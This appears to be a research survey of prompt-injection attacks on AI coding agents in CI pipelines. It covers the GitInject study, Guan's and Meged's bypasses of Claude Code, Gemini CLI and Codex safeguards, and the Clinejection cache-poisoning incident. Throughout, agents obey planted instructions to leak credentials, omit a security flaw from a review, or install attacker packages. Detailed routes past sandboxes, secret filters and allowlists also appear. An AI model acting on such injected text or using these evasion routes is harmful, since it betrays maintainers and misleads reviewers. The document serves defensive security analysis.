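Isbarov and colleagues published *GitInject* in June 2026 and revised it in November. For each run, their software creates a public repository and uploads a real workflow, source files and any secrets the workflow needs. It then opens a pull request or an issue, waits while GitHub runs the workflow, inspects the outcome and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid every bill. They tried eleven attacks on workflows for four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline) and ran each attack five times for each model they tested it on.

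The researchers judged most attacks by the state of the repository, for example by checking whether a token had appeared in a comment. This method prevents the attacker's text from swaying the judgment. It doesn't work when an attack makes a review omit something, because the only evidence is the missing remark. For those attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview graded the reviews, and the researchers checked every verdict by hand.

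Of 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded. A combination counts as a success if the attack worked on any one of the tested models, including GPT-4o mini, which was old by then, so the total is a poor measure of the danger to a project with a current model. The results by model are more useful. The table leaves out denial of wallet, an attack on the project's budget, and two tests of Cline.

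| Model | Successful attacks through pull-request or issue text | Successful attacks through a config file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
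| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused everything that arrived as pull-request or issue text. But four of those six complied with both attacks in a config file, one to steal a credential and the other to manipulate a review.

Cline, running GPT-4o mini, did not reveal the `GITHUB_TOKEN` when asked for it in an issue, but it listed the owner's private repositories in its public reply when that request was presented as a routine diagnostic. The Claude and Gemini workflows resisted both requests. Cline's published workflow let anyone call the agent by mentioning it in a comment, with no further access needed.

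### The same request by two routes

The two columns of the table cover partly different attacks, so the gap between them might come from the attacks themselves rather than from how they reached the agent. Isbarov and colleagues controlled for this by sending the same payload both ways, with the same workflow and model. In one comparison, they asked the Gemini agent to recover its API key. The request failed in all five runs on all three Gemini models when it was in the pull request's description, and succeeded in all five when it was in GEMINI.md.

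For the seven models vulnerable to the config file, it succeeded where the description failed in ten of fourteen comparisons. Both routes worked in the other four, two with GPT-4o mini and one with each of the two Gemini Flash models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both routes. Including them gives ten of eighteen, which is a fairer measure of how often the route decided the outcome. The description never succeeded where the config file failed.

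Each test on GitHub gave the same result in all five runs, which is unusually consistent for language models. To check whether the results depended on the exact wording, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten paraphrases of each payload for each route, then ran each paraphrase once against Claude Code Action with Sonnet 4.5. All 20 paraphrases in config files succeeded, and all 20 in pull-request descriptions failed. Wording evidently didn't cause the difference between the routes here, although this check covered only one model and two attacks.

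The researchers also moved two of the Claude Code attacks to GitLab and to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The attacks placed in config files succeeded in all five runs on both. Those placed in pull request descriptions failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face they stole a token in all five runs and manipulated the review in one. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives a pull request's description the same authority as its configuration, but they did not examine the agent's internals. The results show that config-file injection doesn't depend on features unique to GitHub, and that a badly arranged harness can remove the resistance a model shows elsewhere. They don't test GitLab's own AI product, because the researchers wrote both workflows themselves.

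### A review with something missing

Judgment manipulation makes a reviewing agent overlook or approve a harmful change without stealing anything. To test this, Isbarov and colleagues wrote a pull request that adds protection against cross-site request forgery, an attack in which one website submits a form to another in a logged-in user's name. A site defends against this by putting a secret token in each form and checking it when the form is submitted.

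The new code checks the token with Python's `==` operator, which can stop at the first difference. The time this takes may reveal how much of a guess was right, so an attacker could in principle work out the token piece by piece. The usual fix is a constant-time comparison function, whose running time does not depend on where the difference is. A comment beside the `==` check falsely describes it as constant-time.

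The pull request also adds a CLAUDE.md, in which the attacker tells the reviewer not to report comparison operators in security code, claiming that a separate security team reviews that code. Claude complied, describing the token comparison as properly handled and raising only points unrelated to security. When the researchers submitted the same code without the CLAUDE.md, Claude reported the weak comparison, so it was able to find the flaw but had left it out because of the planted instruction.

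The attack is hard to screen for because the instruction looks ordinary. Large organisations divide reviews between teams, so a real owner might write the same rule. The agent also runs no suspicious command and leaks no token that a scanner could find in a log. Limiting the agent's tools doesn't help either, because the agent can leave a sentence out of its review without using one.

The flaw does no harm until somebody merges the pull request, and a maintainer who looks through the changed files will see a new CLAUDE.md. The danger is greatest where maintainers only skim changes the agent has approved, or where a workflow merges them automatically. Such timing flaws are hard to exploit over a network, and many human reviewers would miss one. Isbarov and colleagues did not test whether a planted rule could hide something blatant, such as code that sends passwords to a stranger.

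Attackers can try the same trick in a pull request's description. When the researchers put a fake internal audit notice there, GPT-4o mini and both Gemini Flash models did not report the flaw. The three Claude models, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still reported it.

### Running up the bill

A project pays its model provider for every token an agent reads or writes. In a denial-of-wallet attack, an outsider submits pull requests that make the agent use as many tokens as possible. This was the only attack in *GitInject* that succeeded on every tool. It worked even on Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had refused every other request in a pull request's description. A model has little reason to refuse an ordinary-looking request for a long answer.

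GitHub limits a description to 65,536 characters, which is about 22,100 tokens for Opus 4.7. Reading it once costs $0.11 at $5 per million input tokens, and a reply that fills the tested limit of 32,000 tokens costs another $0.80 at $25 per million. The total comes to $1.11 rather than $0.91 because Claude Code Action sends the conversation so far back to the model on every turn, so the project pays for the same description several times. A run in which the agent declined still cost $0.32, all of it for input.

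The researchers project that 100 such pull requests would cost the project $32 to $111 and use 400 minutes of runner time. They did not test an attack on that scale, and account limits or GitHub's throttling might cut one short. The cost would be a nuisance for a company, but a volunteer project with a small monthly budget could lose its automatic reviews for the rest of the month. The attacker needs only a GitHub account. The researchers also suggest that an attacker might submit prohibited material until the provider suspends the project's key, but they did not test this because producing the material could be illegal.

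### Why simulations missed most of the attacks

Researchers often test prompt injection in simulations, where software imitates the agent's tools and returns invented results, because this is cheaper than running real workflows. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Isbarov and colleagues adapted ten CI tasks to three such benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. They could compare simulated and live outcomes for 69 combinations of task, model and assignment. The attack succeeded on GitHub in 14 of these, and the simulators missed between 71 and 100 percent of those successes.

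Six of the ten tasks depended on things only a real runner has, such as credentials on its disk, a GitHub command-line tool that is already logged in, or a CLAUDE.md that the harness loads with the owner's authority. The simulated shells returned nothing or an error, so the attack failed even when the model complied. Two other tasks worked in simulation but failed on GitHub, where the agent's sandbox had removed the token or blocked the outbound connection.

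The researchers wrote the tasks knowing that the simulators lacked what six of the tasks needed, so these percentages aren't a general error rate for simulation. The comparison does show that a good score on such a benchmark doesn't establish that an agent is safe in a CI job, because the benchmark leaves out the files and credentials that make the job worth attacking.

Live tests can also rule attacks out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed an attack on a workflow in which Claude repairs failed builds. A message planted in the test log would lead the agent to move a release tag to unreviewed code, and every project that relies on the tag would then download that code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried it from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because it ran only if the triggering event named an associated pull request,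 and GitHub leaves that field empty for forks.

Isbarov and colleagues dropped the attack from their results because only someone who could already push to the repository could carry it out. A workflow that reads logs might still be vulnerable if the attacker doesn't need push access.

### Will better models close the gap?

*GitInject* provides some evidence that newer models may better resist config-file attacks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks tested, while the older Anthropic and OpenAI models complied with both. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, also complied with both. The companies' models ran in different workflows with different tools, so the differences between companies may partly reflect the harness. Isbarov and colleagues consider two attacks per model too few to establish a trend.

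A zero in the table is encouraging, but five runs are also far too few to prove that a model is immune. The researchers calculate that an attack that fails all five times could still have a success rate as high as 43.4 percent, and one that succeeds all five times could have a rate as low as 56.6 percent. Attackers can also keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If an attack had a 4.7 percent chance of success in each independent run, five runs would miss it almost four times out of five.

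No published test of config-file injection in CI appears to cover later models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. In tests in other settings, newer models were not consistently more resistant to injection. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, 26.3 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-5 and 12.6 percent against GPT-5.4. The small GPT-5 Nano had a lower rate than either, at 8.4 percent, while the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview had a rate of 41.9 percent, higher than that of GPT-4o mini.

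*APEX-Harm* (2026), a study of agents in shared office workspaces, found several models highly resistant to injected prompts, but the same agents often ran scripts without reading them. When an attacker had replaced a script that the task required, the attack succeeded 81 to 84 percent of the time on average, and every time with two versions of GPT-5.6. Resistance to the kind of attack that developers have worked on evidently does not always carry over to other kinds, and *GitInject*'s paired tests show the same pattern.

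A planted instruction may remain a threat after an agent refuses to follow it. In *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of instructions planted in the files that agents keep between sessions, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised one planted rule and declined to follow it. But it left the deletion to the user, and the rule was still there in later sessions. Similarly, a CI review agent that ignores a planted CLAUDE.md leaves the file in the pull request. If a maintainer merges it, every later run loads the file from the default branch, perhaps with a weaker model.

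Isbarov and colleagues point out that once the harness has loaded a contributor's file, the model can't distinguish it from one the owner wrote. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 presumably judged the instructions by their content. This is reasonable for an order to publish a credential, which no owner would give. It works less well for a rule about who reviews what, because a model that ignores such a rule from an attacker may also ignore it from the owner.

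For pull requests, the harness can load the owner's version of these files from the base branch while the agent reads the contributor's version as part of the diff. This is possible because the harness can identify which branch a file came from, even though the model cannot. Anthropic's fix for `.mcp.json` works this way. A project that did the same with CLAUDE.md would lose little, since a proposed change to the agent's rules would take effect after a maintainer accepted it. Isbarov and colleagues conclude that removing the trust in these files would remove the feature, which is too pessimistic for pull requests.

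## How credentials reach the agent and leave the runner

An agent can leak a credential only if it can read one and then put it where the attacker can see it, whether the attacker's instructions arrive in an issue or in a planted CLAUDE.md. A CI runner makes both steps fairly easy, because jobs need credentials, ordinary steps in a job leave extra copies on the machine, and most jobs end by publishing something.

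### Where a job holds its credentials

The workflow file shows which secrets the maintainer has passed to each step, but it doesn't show every credential on the runner. `actions/checkout` uses the `GITHUB_TOKEN` to fetch the project, and by default it saves the token in the repository's git settings so that later steps can push commits without logging in. Recent versions save it in a temporary file that those settings point to. Unless the maintainer turns this off with the `persist-credentials` setting, a tool that can read files anywhere on the runner may find the token, even if the workflow never passes it to the agent.

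Secrets usually reach a step as environment variables. A process passes its variables to every program it starts unless it removes them first, so a shell command that the agent runs can receive all of them, including the model provider's API key. Some harnesses strip credentials from the shell's environment, but the key stays in the parent process because the harness needs it to call the model on every turn. On an ordinary Linux runner, one process can often inspect another that belongs to the same user, so the shell command may still be able to read the key.

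Earlier steps can also expose credentials to the agent, because all the steps in a job share a disk. A step that logs in to a cloud provider or a package registry often saves the login to a file for later commands to use. A maintainer who adds an agent to an existing build job may therefore give it access to a publishing token meant for another purpose.

The agent's GitHub token can also be more powerful than the maintainer expects. Claude Code Action needs Anthropic's Claude GitHub App and uses the app's token unless the workflow specifies another. GMO Flatt Security, which studied the action, considers the app's default permissions powerful enough to be a risk. A `permissions` block limits only the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, so a maintainer who restricts that token may still be running an agent with a stronger one.

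The Hacker News (2026) advises maintainers to give workflows that let outsiders start Claude no secrets beyond the Anthropic API key and the `GITHUB_TOKEN`. A reviewer can hardly work with less, but both are still worth stealing. Unlike the short-lived token, the API key works until someone revokes it, and the project pays for the thief's usage.

### Ways out of the runner

A reviewing agent can post a key in a comment, just as it posts its findings, but a maintainer may notice it there. A key in the run's log is less likely to be noticed. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, points out that outsiders can open the logs of a public repository and few maintainers read them. Claude Code Action also posted a summary of its work to a panel on each run's public page, which The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action*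 calls a ready-made channel for theft. An agent that is allowed to commit can write a credential into a file on a branch or in a pull request. An agent may also be able to send one over the network.

In a public repository, the workflow file is also public. Microsoft notes that an attacker can read the configuration first and choose one of these outlets that it leaves open.

GitHub tries to stop credentials from leaking by masking known secrets in logs and scanning for text that looks like a key. These filters match text, so they can miss a credential that a language model has rewritten. In Microsoft's test, the agent altered the key before printing it, and GitHub's scanner did not detect it.

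Blocking unknown hosts doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a project allows its runner to contact only the model provider and GitHub. The agent can still read a stranger's issue on GitHub and post a reply containing a key, which the attacker can then read in a browser. The firewall has to permit that connection for the agent to do its job, and from the outside, a request that posts a stolen key looks like one that posts a review. GitHub plans to add a firewall for outgoing traffic to Actions, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. It would stop an agent from contacting an attacker's server, but not from posting a key in a comment.

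### Comment and Control

Security researcher Aonan Guan built a series of attacks on this observation and published them on 15 April 2026. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him extend the work beyond the first product. The attacks' name is a play on "command and control", the term for the servers intruders use to direct machines they have broken into. Here GitHub takes the place of the server. The attacker writes a title or comment on GitHub, the agent acts on it, and the stolen credential comes back through the same site.

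Guan began with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action, separate from Claude Code Action, that has Claude look for vulnerabilities in pull requests. The action copied the pull request's title straight into the prompt, started Claude without restricting its tools, and let every command inherit the runner's environment variables. Guan wrote a title that led Claude to run commands that exposed the Anthropic API key and the `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and the action published both in a comment as a security finding. The attack worked largely because Claude had more access than it needed, since a reviewer that only reads code doesn't need a shell.

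Anthropic's fix blocked only the command that had exposed the variables and added security advice to the documentation. Guan objects that other commands give the same result, and recommends allowing only the few tools the reviewer needs. His objection is well founded, but SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he did not attempt a full bypass of the repaired version, so he has not demonstrated it.

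As Guan acknowledges, the attack also needs a workflow that gives secrets to a stranger's pull request, for example through `pull_request_target`.

No such limit protected the second product, Google's action for Gemini CLI, because workflows triggered by issues do receive secrets. Guan and his colleagues added text to an issue, and the agent treated that text as trusted content. The text overrode the safety instructions in the prompt, and the agent posted its own API key as a public comment. Aikido had obtained much the same result from Google's own issue workflow a few months earlier. Google responded to Guan's report by giving the model further instructions, which SecurityWeek calls "guardrail prompts". This strengthened only the kind of safeguard that the attack had overridden, and the agent kept the same tools and the same key.

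GitHub's Copilot Agent, which writes code for issues that people assign to it, had the most protection of the three. An attacker could not start it alone, because someone with access had to assign the issue, but the attacker could hide instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display. GitHub had also added a filter on environment variables, a scan for secrets and a network firewall around the model, and Guan got past all of them. GitHub said it was exploring ways to restrict the exposure further.

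These demonstrations prove that each path existed, but researchers with time to prepare carried them out. Guan gives no success rates, so a maintainer can't estimate from this work how often an attempt would succeed.

### A sandbox around one tool

Microsoft's June 2026 study of Claude Code Action covers a product with much better defences. When a workflow admits users without write access, the action automatically runs shell commands in a sandbox and removes credentials from their environment. If an injected instruction makes Claude run a shell command, that environment contains no key to steal.

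Claude can also read files with a separate tool, which Anthropic had not put in the sandbox. The harness carried out each read inside its own process, which still held the Anthropic API key. Linux presents information about running processes as files, so the tool could also read the harness's environment. Microsoft's researchers used this route in a test workflow with the protection for untrusted users switched on. The injected text also had to persuade Claude to print a credential. Claude would probably have refused a plain request, so the researchers presented it as routine work.

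Anthropic had isolated the agent's shell from the harness's memory but had not isolated the file reader. Microsoft reported the gap on 29 April, and on 5 May Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.128, which refuses to read a number of sensitive system files. This closes the route Microsoft used, but the file reader still runs in the process that holds the key, so the protection depends on the list of forbidden files being complete.

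To find the gap, the researchers first had an AI model probe the running action from outside for an hour, which produced nothing. They made progress after giving the model the action's source code and the software underneath it, and steering its analysis. A maintainer who installed the action and read its documentation would have been unlikely to discover that two tools with access to the same runner were subject to different rules.

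### Three vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, looked for such inconsistencies in the products of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Novee disclosed his findings in late July 2026, and he presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August. Witts (2026) explains in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged tested each agent on its vendor's own repository with default settings so that no vendor could blame a careless customer.

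He got past Claude Code Action's protections three times, finding a new route each time Anthropic fixed the previous one. At first the action let Claude run a few git commands and ran 23 checks on each one for hidden shell commands. One argument passed the checks as harmless text, but git treated it as the name of a program to start, so an outsider could run any code on the runner. Anthropic removed the shell access that made this possible.

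The next route exploited a mismatch between two lists in Claude Code. Commands on the first list were approved automatically because they only read data, but only those also on a second, shorter list were confined to the project's folder. The rest could read files elsewhere on the runner, including credentials, and the results appeared in the run's public summary. According to Meged, Anthropic at first replied that the restriction had never been meant as a security barrier. It then stopped the results from appearing in the summary, but the commands could still read the files.

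Once the summary was gone, Meged found another way to get data out, through the tool that fetches web pages. Claude Code kept a list of websites it could visit without permission, mostly to read documentation. The list included Hugging Face, where anyone can publish. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the entry for this flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, explains that the approval covered every page on the site and applied despite a maintainer's own restrictions on tools. Hugging Face publishes download counts, so an attacker could use them to work out the data from which pages the agent had fetched. The agent did not have to post anything on GitHub or connect to the attacker's server. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

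This last case complicates the usual advice to permit only reputable hosts. Hugging Face is reputable, and the agent only read from it, but the agent could still leak data through it because strangers control some of its pages and can see how often anyone visits them. The same is true of GitHub and many package registries.

Google's Gemini CLI failed in several places. Its harness gave the shell a cleaned copy of the environment, but the shell could still read the secrets of the parent process, according to Witts. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces Google's advisory of 24 April, which describes two further failures:

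- When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, as it does in CI, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it. A pull request could supply those settings, and hostile ones could run code on the machine.
- In the mode that approves every tool call, it ignored the detailed list of permitted commands. A maintainer who had allowed one harmless command had in effect allowed all of them.

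The second failure is more troubling for a careful maintainer because Google recommended a strict list of permitted commands for this situation. Aikido's attack on Google's issue workflow used only permitted commands. Meged showed that even a shorter list might not have restricted the agent.

Google changed both behaviours in Gemini CLI 0.39.1. The program now enforces the list and loads a folder's settings only after somebody has marked the folder as trusted. Google warned that workflows could fail silently until their owners adjusted them. Maintainers must now decide whether to trust the folder. Those whose workflows handle only trusted contributions should set a variable that declares it trusted. Those who handle strangers' contributions should first follow Google's guide to hardening the workflow, then set the same variable. If they set it without following the guide, the workflow is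 again exposed to hostile settings.

A workflow in OpenAI's repository ran Codex twice in the same folder, first with few privileges and then with more. An attacker could use the first run to write an AGENTS.md file, which the second run would load as its instructions. This is a form of config-file injection that doesn't require a pull request, because the agent writes the file. Codex's sandbox protects certain paths, but AGENTS.md was not among them. OpenAI split the workflow into separate jobs, which don't share a disk.

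Accounts differ on how much Meged took. Witts reports that he stole secrets from the vendors' repositories, while Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports theft only from Anthropic's pipeline. Both agree that he ran the attacks against all three vendors. Witts reports that the vendors have patched every flaw, but eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) warns that organisations with similar default configurations may still be exposed. OpenAI, for example, split one of its workflows into two jobs, which does not protect a project that built its own workflow on the same pattern.

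### Is the model at fault, or the harness?

Meged told Help Net Security that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" and that the vulnerabilities lay in how the harness decides what to trust. One component approves a command because it only reads data, and another publishes the output by default. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they publish a secret. Meged wants the harness to check again when it uses a result, instead of relying on a label that another component attached earlier.

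Guan also declines to call the injection a bug, since an agent that reviews pull requests has to read their titles. He blames the decision to give an agent powerful tools and secrets on the machine where it reads strangers' text. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* instead emphasizes the model's difficulty in telling data from instructions, and describes such flaws as closer to model behaviour than to coding errors.

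The cases support Meged on an important point. In Gemini CLI, hostile settings could run code before the program started its sandbox, so a better model would not have helped. In the attacks on Claude Code, both the model and the harness had to fail. A model that always refused malicious instructions would have stopped those attacks, but nobody has such a model. Anthropic can, however, fix a faulty check and test the fix.

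Meged's account fits other cases less well. In Aikido's attack on the Gemini workflow, the agent used a command that Google had deliberately allowed, and no later component misread an earlier decision. Claude Code Security Review had few checks whose decisions could be misread. Guan's explanation covers these cases and most of Meged's, because none of the thefts would have been possible on a machine without secrets. Checking again before publication would also be hard to do well, since a filter that looks for a key can miss an altered one.

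Anthropic told Guan that its security reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which leaves the maintainer responsible for keeping hostile text away from it. That conflicts with the tool's purpose, which is to inspect code that may be malicious. GitHub called the Copilot weakness a known architectural limitation, which is candid but gives maintainers no patch to install. Google treated Guan's report as a prompting problem and Meged's as a problem of trust between components, and its response to Meged went much further.

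Meged criticizes Anthropic for rewarding and fixing each finding separately. He says each patch showed him where the boundary had moved and so where to look next, while paying for each finding made the matter seem closed. He adds that the fixes were competent and that Anthropic was right to pay. The patches also made theft more work, since an attacker could at first run arbitrary code and eventually had to infer a secret from download counts. But the file reading that Anthropic had considered harmless remained available throughout, and the later attacks used it to get the secret.

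### What the vendors disclosed

A vendor normally announces a security flaw in an advisory, and the flaw gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a catalogue that scanning tools check automatically. The severity scores below use CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10.

| Finding | Severity | Bounty | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Guan) | 9.4, critical | $100 | No CVE or advisory when Guan published |
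| Gemini CLI Action (Guan and colleagues) | None given | $1,337 | No CVE or advisory when Guan published |
| Copilot Agent (Guan) | None given | $500 | No CVE or advisory when Guan published |
| Gemini CLI trust and allowlist (Meged and others) | 10.0, critical | None given | Advisory on 24 April 2026, CVE on 24 June |
| Claude Code's pre-approved website (Meged) | 6.0, medium | Paid, amount not given | CVE on 23 June 2026 |

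Guan reported the Claude flaw in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the method could also reach GitHub tokens. When he confirmed that it could, Anthropic raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100 in November. GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had designed the product to prevent this kind of exposure, and GitHub reopened the report and paid in March 2026. The Next Web found that none of the three vendors had issued an advisory or a CVE for his findings by April.

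Google published its advisory nine days after Guan's post, but it covered the flaws that Meged and a researcher at Pillar Security had reported. The CVE followed two months later. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes only the hostile settings file, so anyone who reads only the CVE won't learn that the list of permitted commands also failed. Microsoft's account of the file-reading gap in Claude Code gives the fixed version but no CVE.

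Coding agents outside CI have a similar record. A presentation at Black Hat (2026) lists four reports of command injection in Claude Code, two in Gemini CLI and one in Codex. Only two of these reports, both for Claude Code, received CVEs.

The severity scores are a poor guide to which flaw a maintainer should worry about first. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the Gemini CLI flaw 10.0 under the current version of the scale and 7.8 under the previous version, but OSV lists 10.0 under that previous version. A score of 10.0 also doesn't mean that attackers are using the flaw. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), which tracks evidence of exploitation, still listed it as not known to be exploited on 15 November 2026. That is mildly reassuring, though people might never notice a key that leaks through an ordinary log.

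A missing CVE does the most harm to projects that pin their versions. Pinning an action means specifying the exact release a workflow should use. Security guides recommend it because an attacker who takes over the action can't then push hostile code to everyone at once. But pinning also blocks fixes, so a pinned project relies on a scanner or an advisory to learn that it should upgrade, and for Guan's findings it had neither. Guan told The Register that he knew some users were on a vulnerable version (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*). Copilot users are less exposed to this problem because GitHub runs that agent itself and can change it for everyone.

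Maintainers who use Google's action can easily be mistaken about whether they have the fix. By default, the action downloads the latest Gemini CLI on every run, so most projects received the fix automatically. Projects that had pinned a vulnerable version with the `gemini_cli_version` option kept it until someone changed the number.

Even an advisory with a CVE doesn't fix workflows that maintainers have copied. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start the agent, and many repositories copied the file with that setting. Updating the action gives them a newer harness but doesn't change their YAML, so any GitHub account can still start the agent.

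## Attacks and attempts on public repositories

Cline, an open-source coding agent, ran a workflow with the setting that lets any GitHub account start the agent. In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline's software. The incident, known as Clinejection, is the best-documented case of real harm linked to agentic workflow injection. Its history includes a researcher's demonstration, an attempt by an unknown outsider and a confirmed compromise, which retellings often conflate. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, while an attempt shows that somebody tried it on a live project, whether or not the agent followed the injected instructions. Confirming a compromise requires evidence of stolen access or altered software.

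### An agent to sort Cline's issues

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that had Claude analyse each new issue. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start Claude by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. The workflow also copied the issue's title into the prompt. Its `GITHUB_TOKEN` could edit issues but not change code, and the only secret directly within reach was the Anthropic API key.

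Security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) noticed the flaw within days and later described it in *Clinejection*. He tested it on a mirror of Cline's repository with his own API key. His issue title presented installing a software package as a step Claude had to complete before it could sort the issue. Claude, running on Opus 4.5, installed the package in every attempt, though Khan does not say how many he made. A package can run a script during installation, so his code ran on the runner without Claude having read it.

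Khan's request was probably harder to recognise as an attack than those the Claude models refused in *GitInject*, because installing a tool is an ordinary step in many jobs.

### How one job can change what another job runs

An attacker who controlled the triage job could steal an API key and edit issues. Cline's publishing tokens were in a separate workflow that released a test version every night. That workflow ran no agent and read no issues, but it shared a cache with the triage job.

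A workflow run can save a folder of third-party packages in the cache under a key, and a later run that uses the same key restores that folder. Cline's nightly workflow built its key from the runner's operating system and a hash of the file that lists the project's dependencies. That file is public, so anyone could work out the key. At the time, GitHub let every workflow that ran on the default branch write to that branch's cache, even if the workflow file never mentioned caching. The limits on the triage job's token did not prevent these writes.

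Khan describes how an attacker could get from one job to the other:

1. Code in the triage job fills the cache with junk until GitHub removes the legitimate folder to make room.
2. The same code stores an altered folder under the key that the nightly workflow uses.
3. The nightly workflow asks for its packages and receives the altered folder.
4. Code from that folder runs in the nightly job, which holds the publishing tokens.

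The first step is necessary because no job can overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job's token could not delete one. This step became much easier in November 2025, a month before Cline added its agent. GitHub had been removing excess entries only once a day, but it then began removing them as soon as a repository's cache exceeded 10 GB, so an attacker could finish within minutes. The nightly job used the folder because its key matched, and a key doesn't record which job stored the folder.

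The tokens also gave more access than a nightly build needed. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a token to a publisher, and npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, ties it to a package. Cline used the same publisher and the same npm package for its nightly and regular versions, so the nightly tokens could also publish the regular versions.

In the mirror, Khan tested only the injection. He worked out the rest of the attack from Cline's public workflow files and his experience using the same cache technique on other projects. GitHub's restriction on cache writes, introduced in June 2026, now blocks this route.

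### The report and the unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and tried to reach Cline three more times over the next five weeks. Cline did nothing until Khan published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the AI workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. According to Rizwan, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Cline had checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one.

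On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone claiming to have working credentials for npm and OpenVSX, one of the extension marketplaces. He passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all its earlier tokens.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program itself was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release, and the only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token.

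*Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads and reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays another company's blog post, presents the 4,000 downloads as 4,000 compromised machines. Download counts also include automated systems and repeat installations, so the number of affected developers may be well below 4,000.

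Cline maintains that nobody received malicious code, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and GitHub's advisory rated the incident low severity. But OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the release as malicious code. That label is reasonable for software that installs something its users didn't ask for, especially an agent that can run commands and read files. The harm was still small compared with what the token allowed. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker with the marketplace tokens could also have sent a back door to the millions of developers who use Cline's editor extension. Cline had successfully replaced those tokens on 9 February, and its audit found no other unauthorised release.

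Cline no longer uses caches in any workflow that holds publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm token, the kind that survived the clean-up, with a temporary credential that GitHub Actions issues for each release. An attacker whose code runs inside the release workflow could still misuse the temporary credential, so removing the caches is at least as important.

### What the attacker is known to have done

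Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed part of the attack from public records of GitHub activity. On 28 January, an account whose name imitated GitHub Actions posted a prompt injection in a new issue in Cline's repository. About five minutes later, the issue had been closed and retitled "user error".

Cline's nightly workflow then failed several times between 31 January and 3 February. Khan found that a clean-up step in those runs had failed without printing anything, which almost never happens in normal use. A cache-poisoning tool he had published leaves this trace when something goes wrong, so he concluded that somebody had apparently poisoned the cache, perhaps with his tool.

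| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An outsider puts instructions for the agent in an issue | Bargury found such an issue in public records |
| Claude follows the instructions | Khan showed this in a mirror; neither he nor Cline has published a log of it from Cline's own repository |
| The attacker poisons the cache | Failed nightly runs contain the trace of a known tool |
| The attacker steals the npm token | Somebody later used the token, but how they got it is an inference |
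| The attacker publishes version 2.3.0 | Rizwan confirms it |

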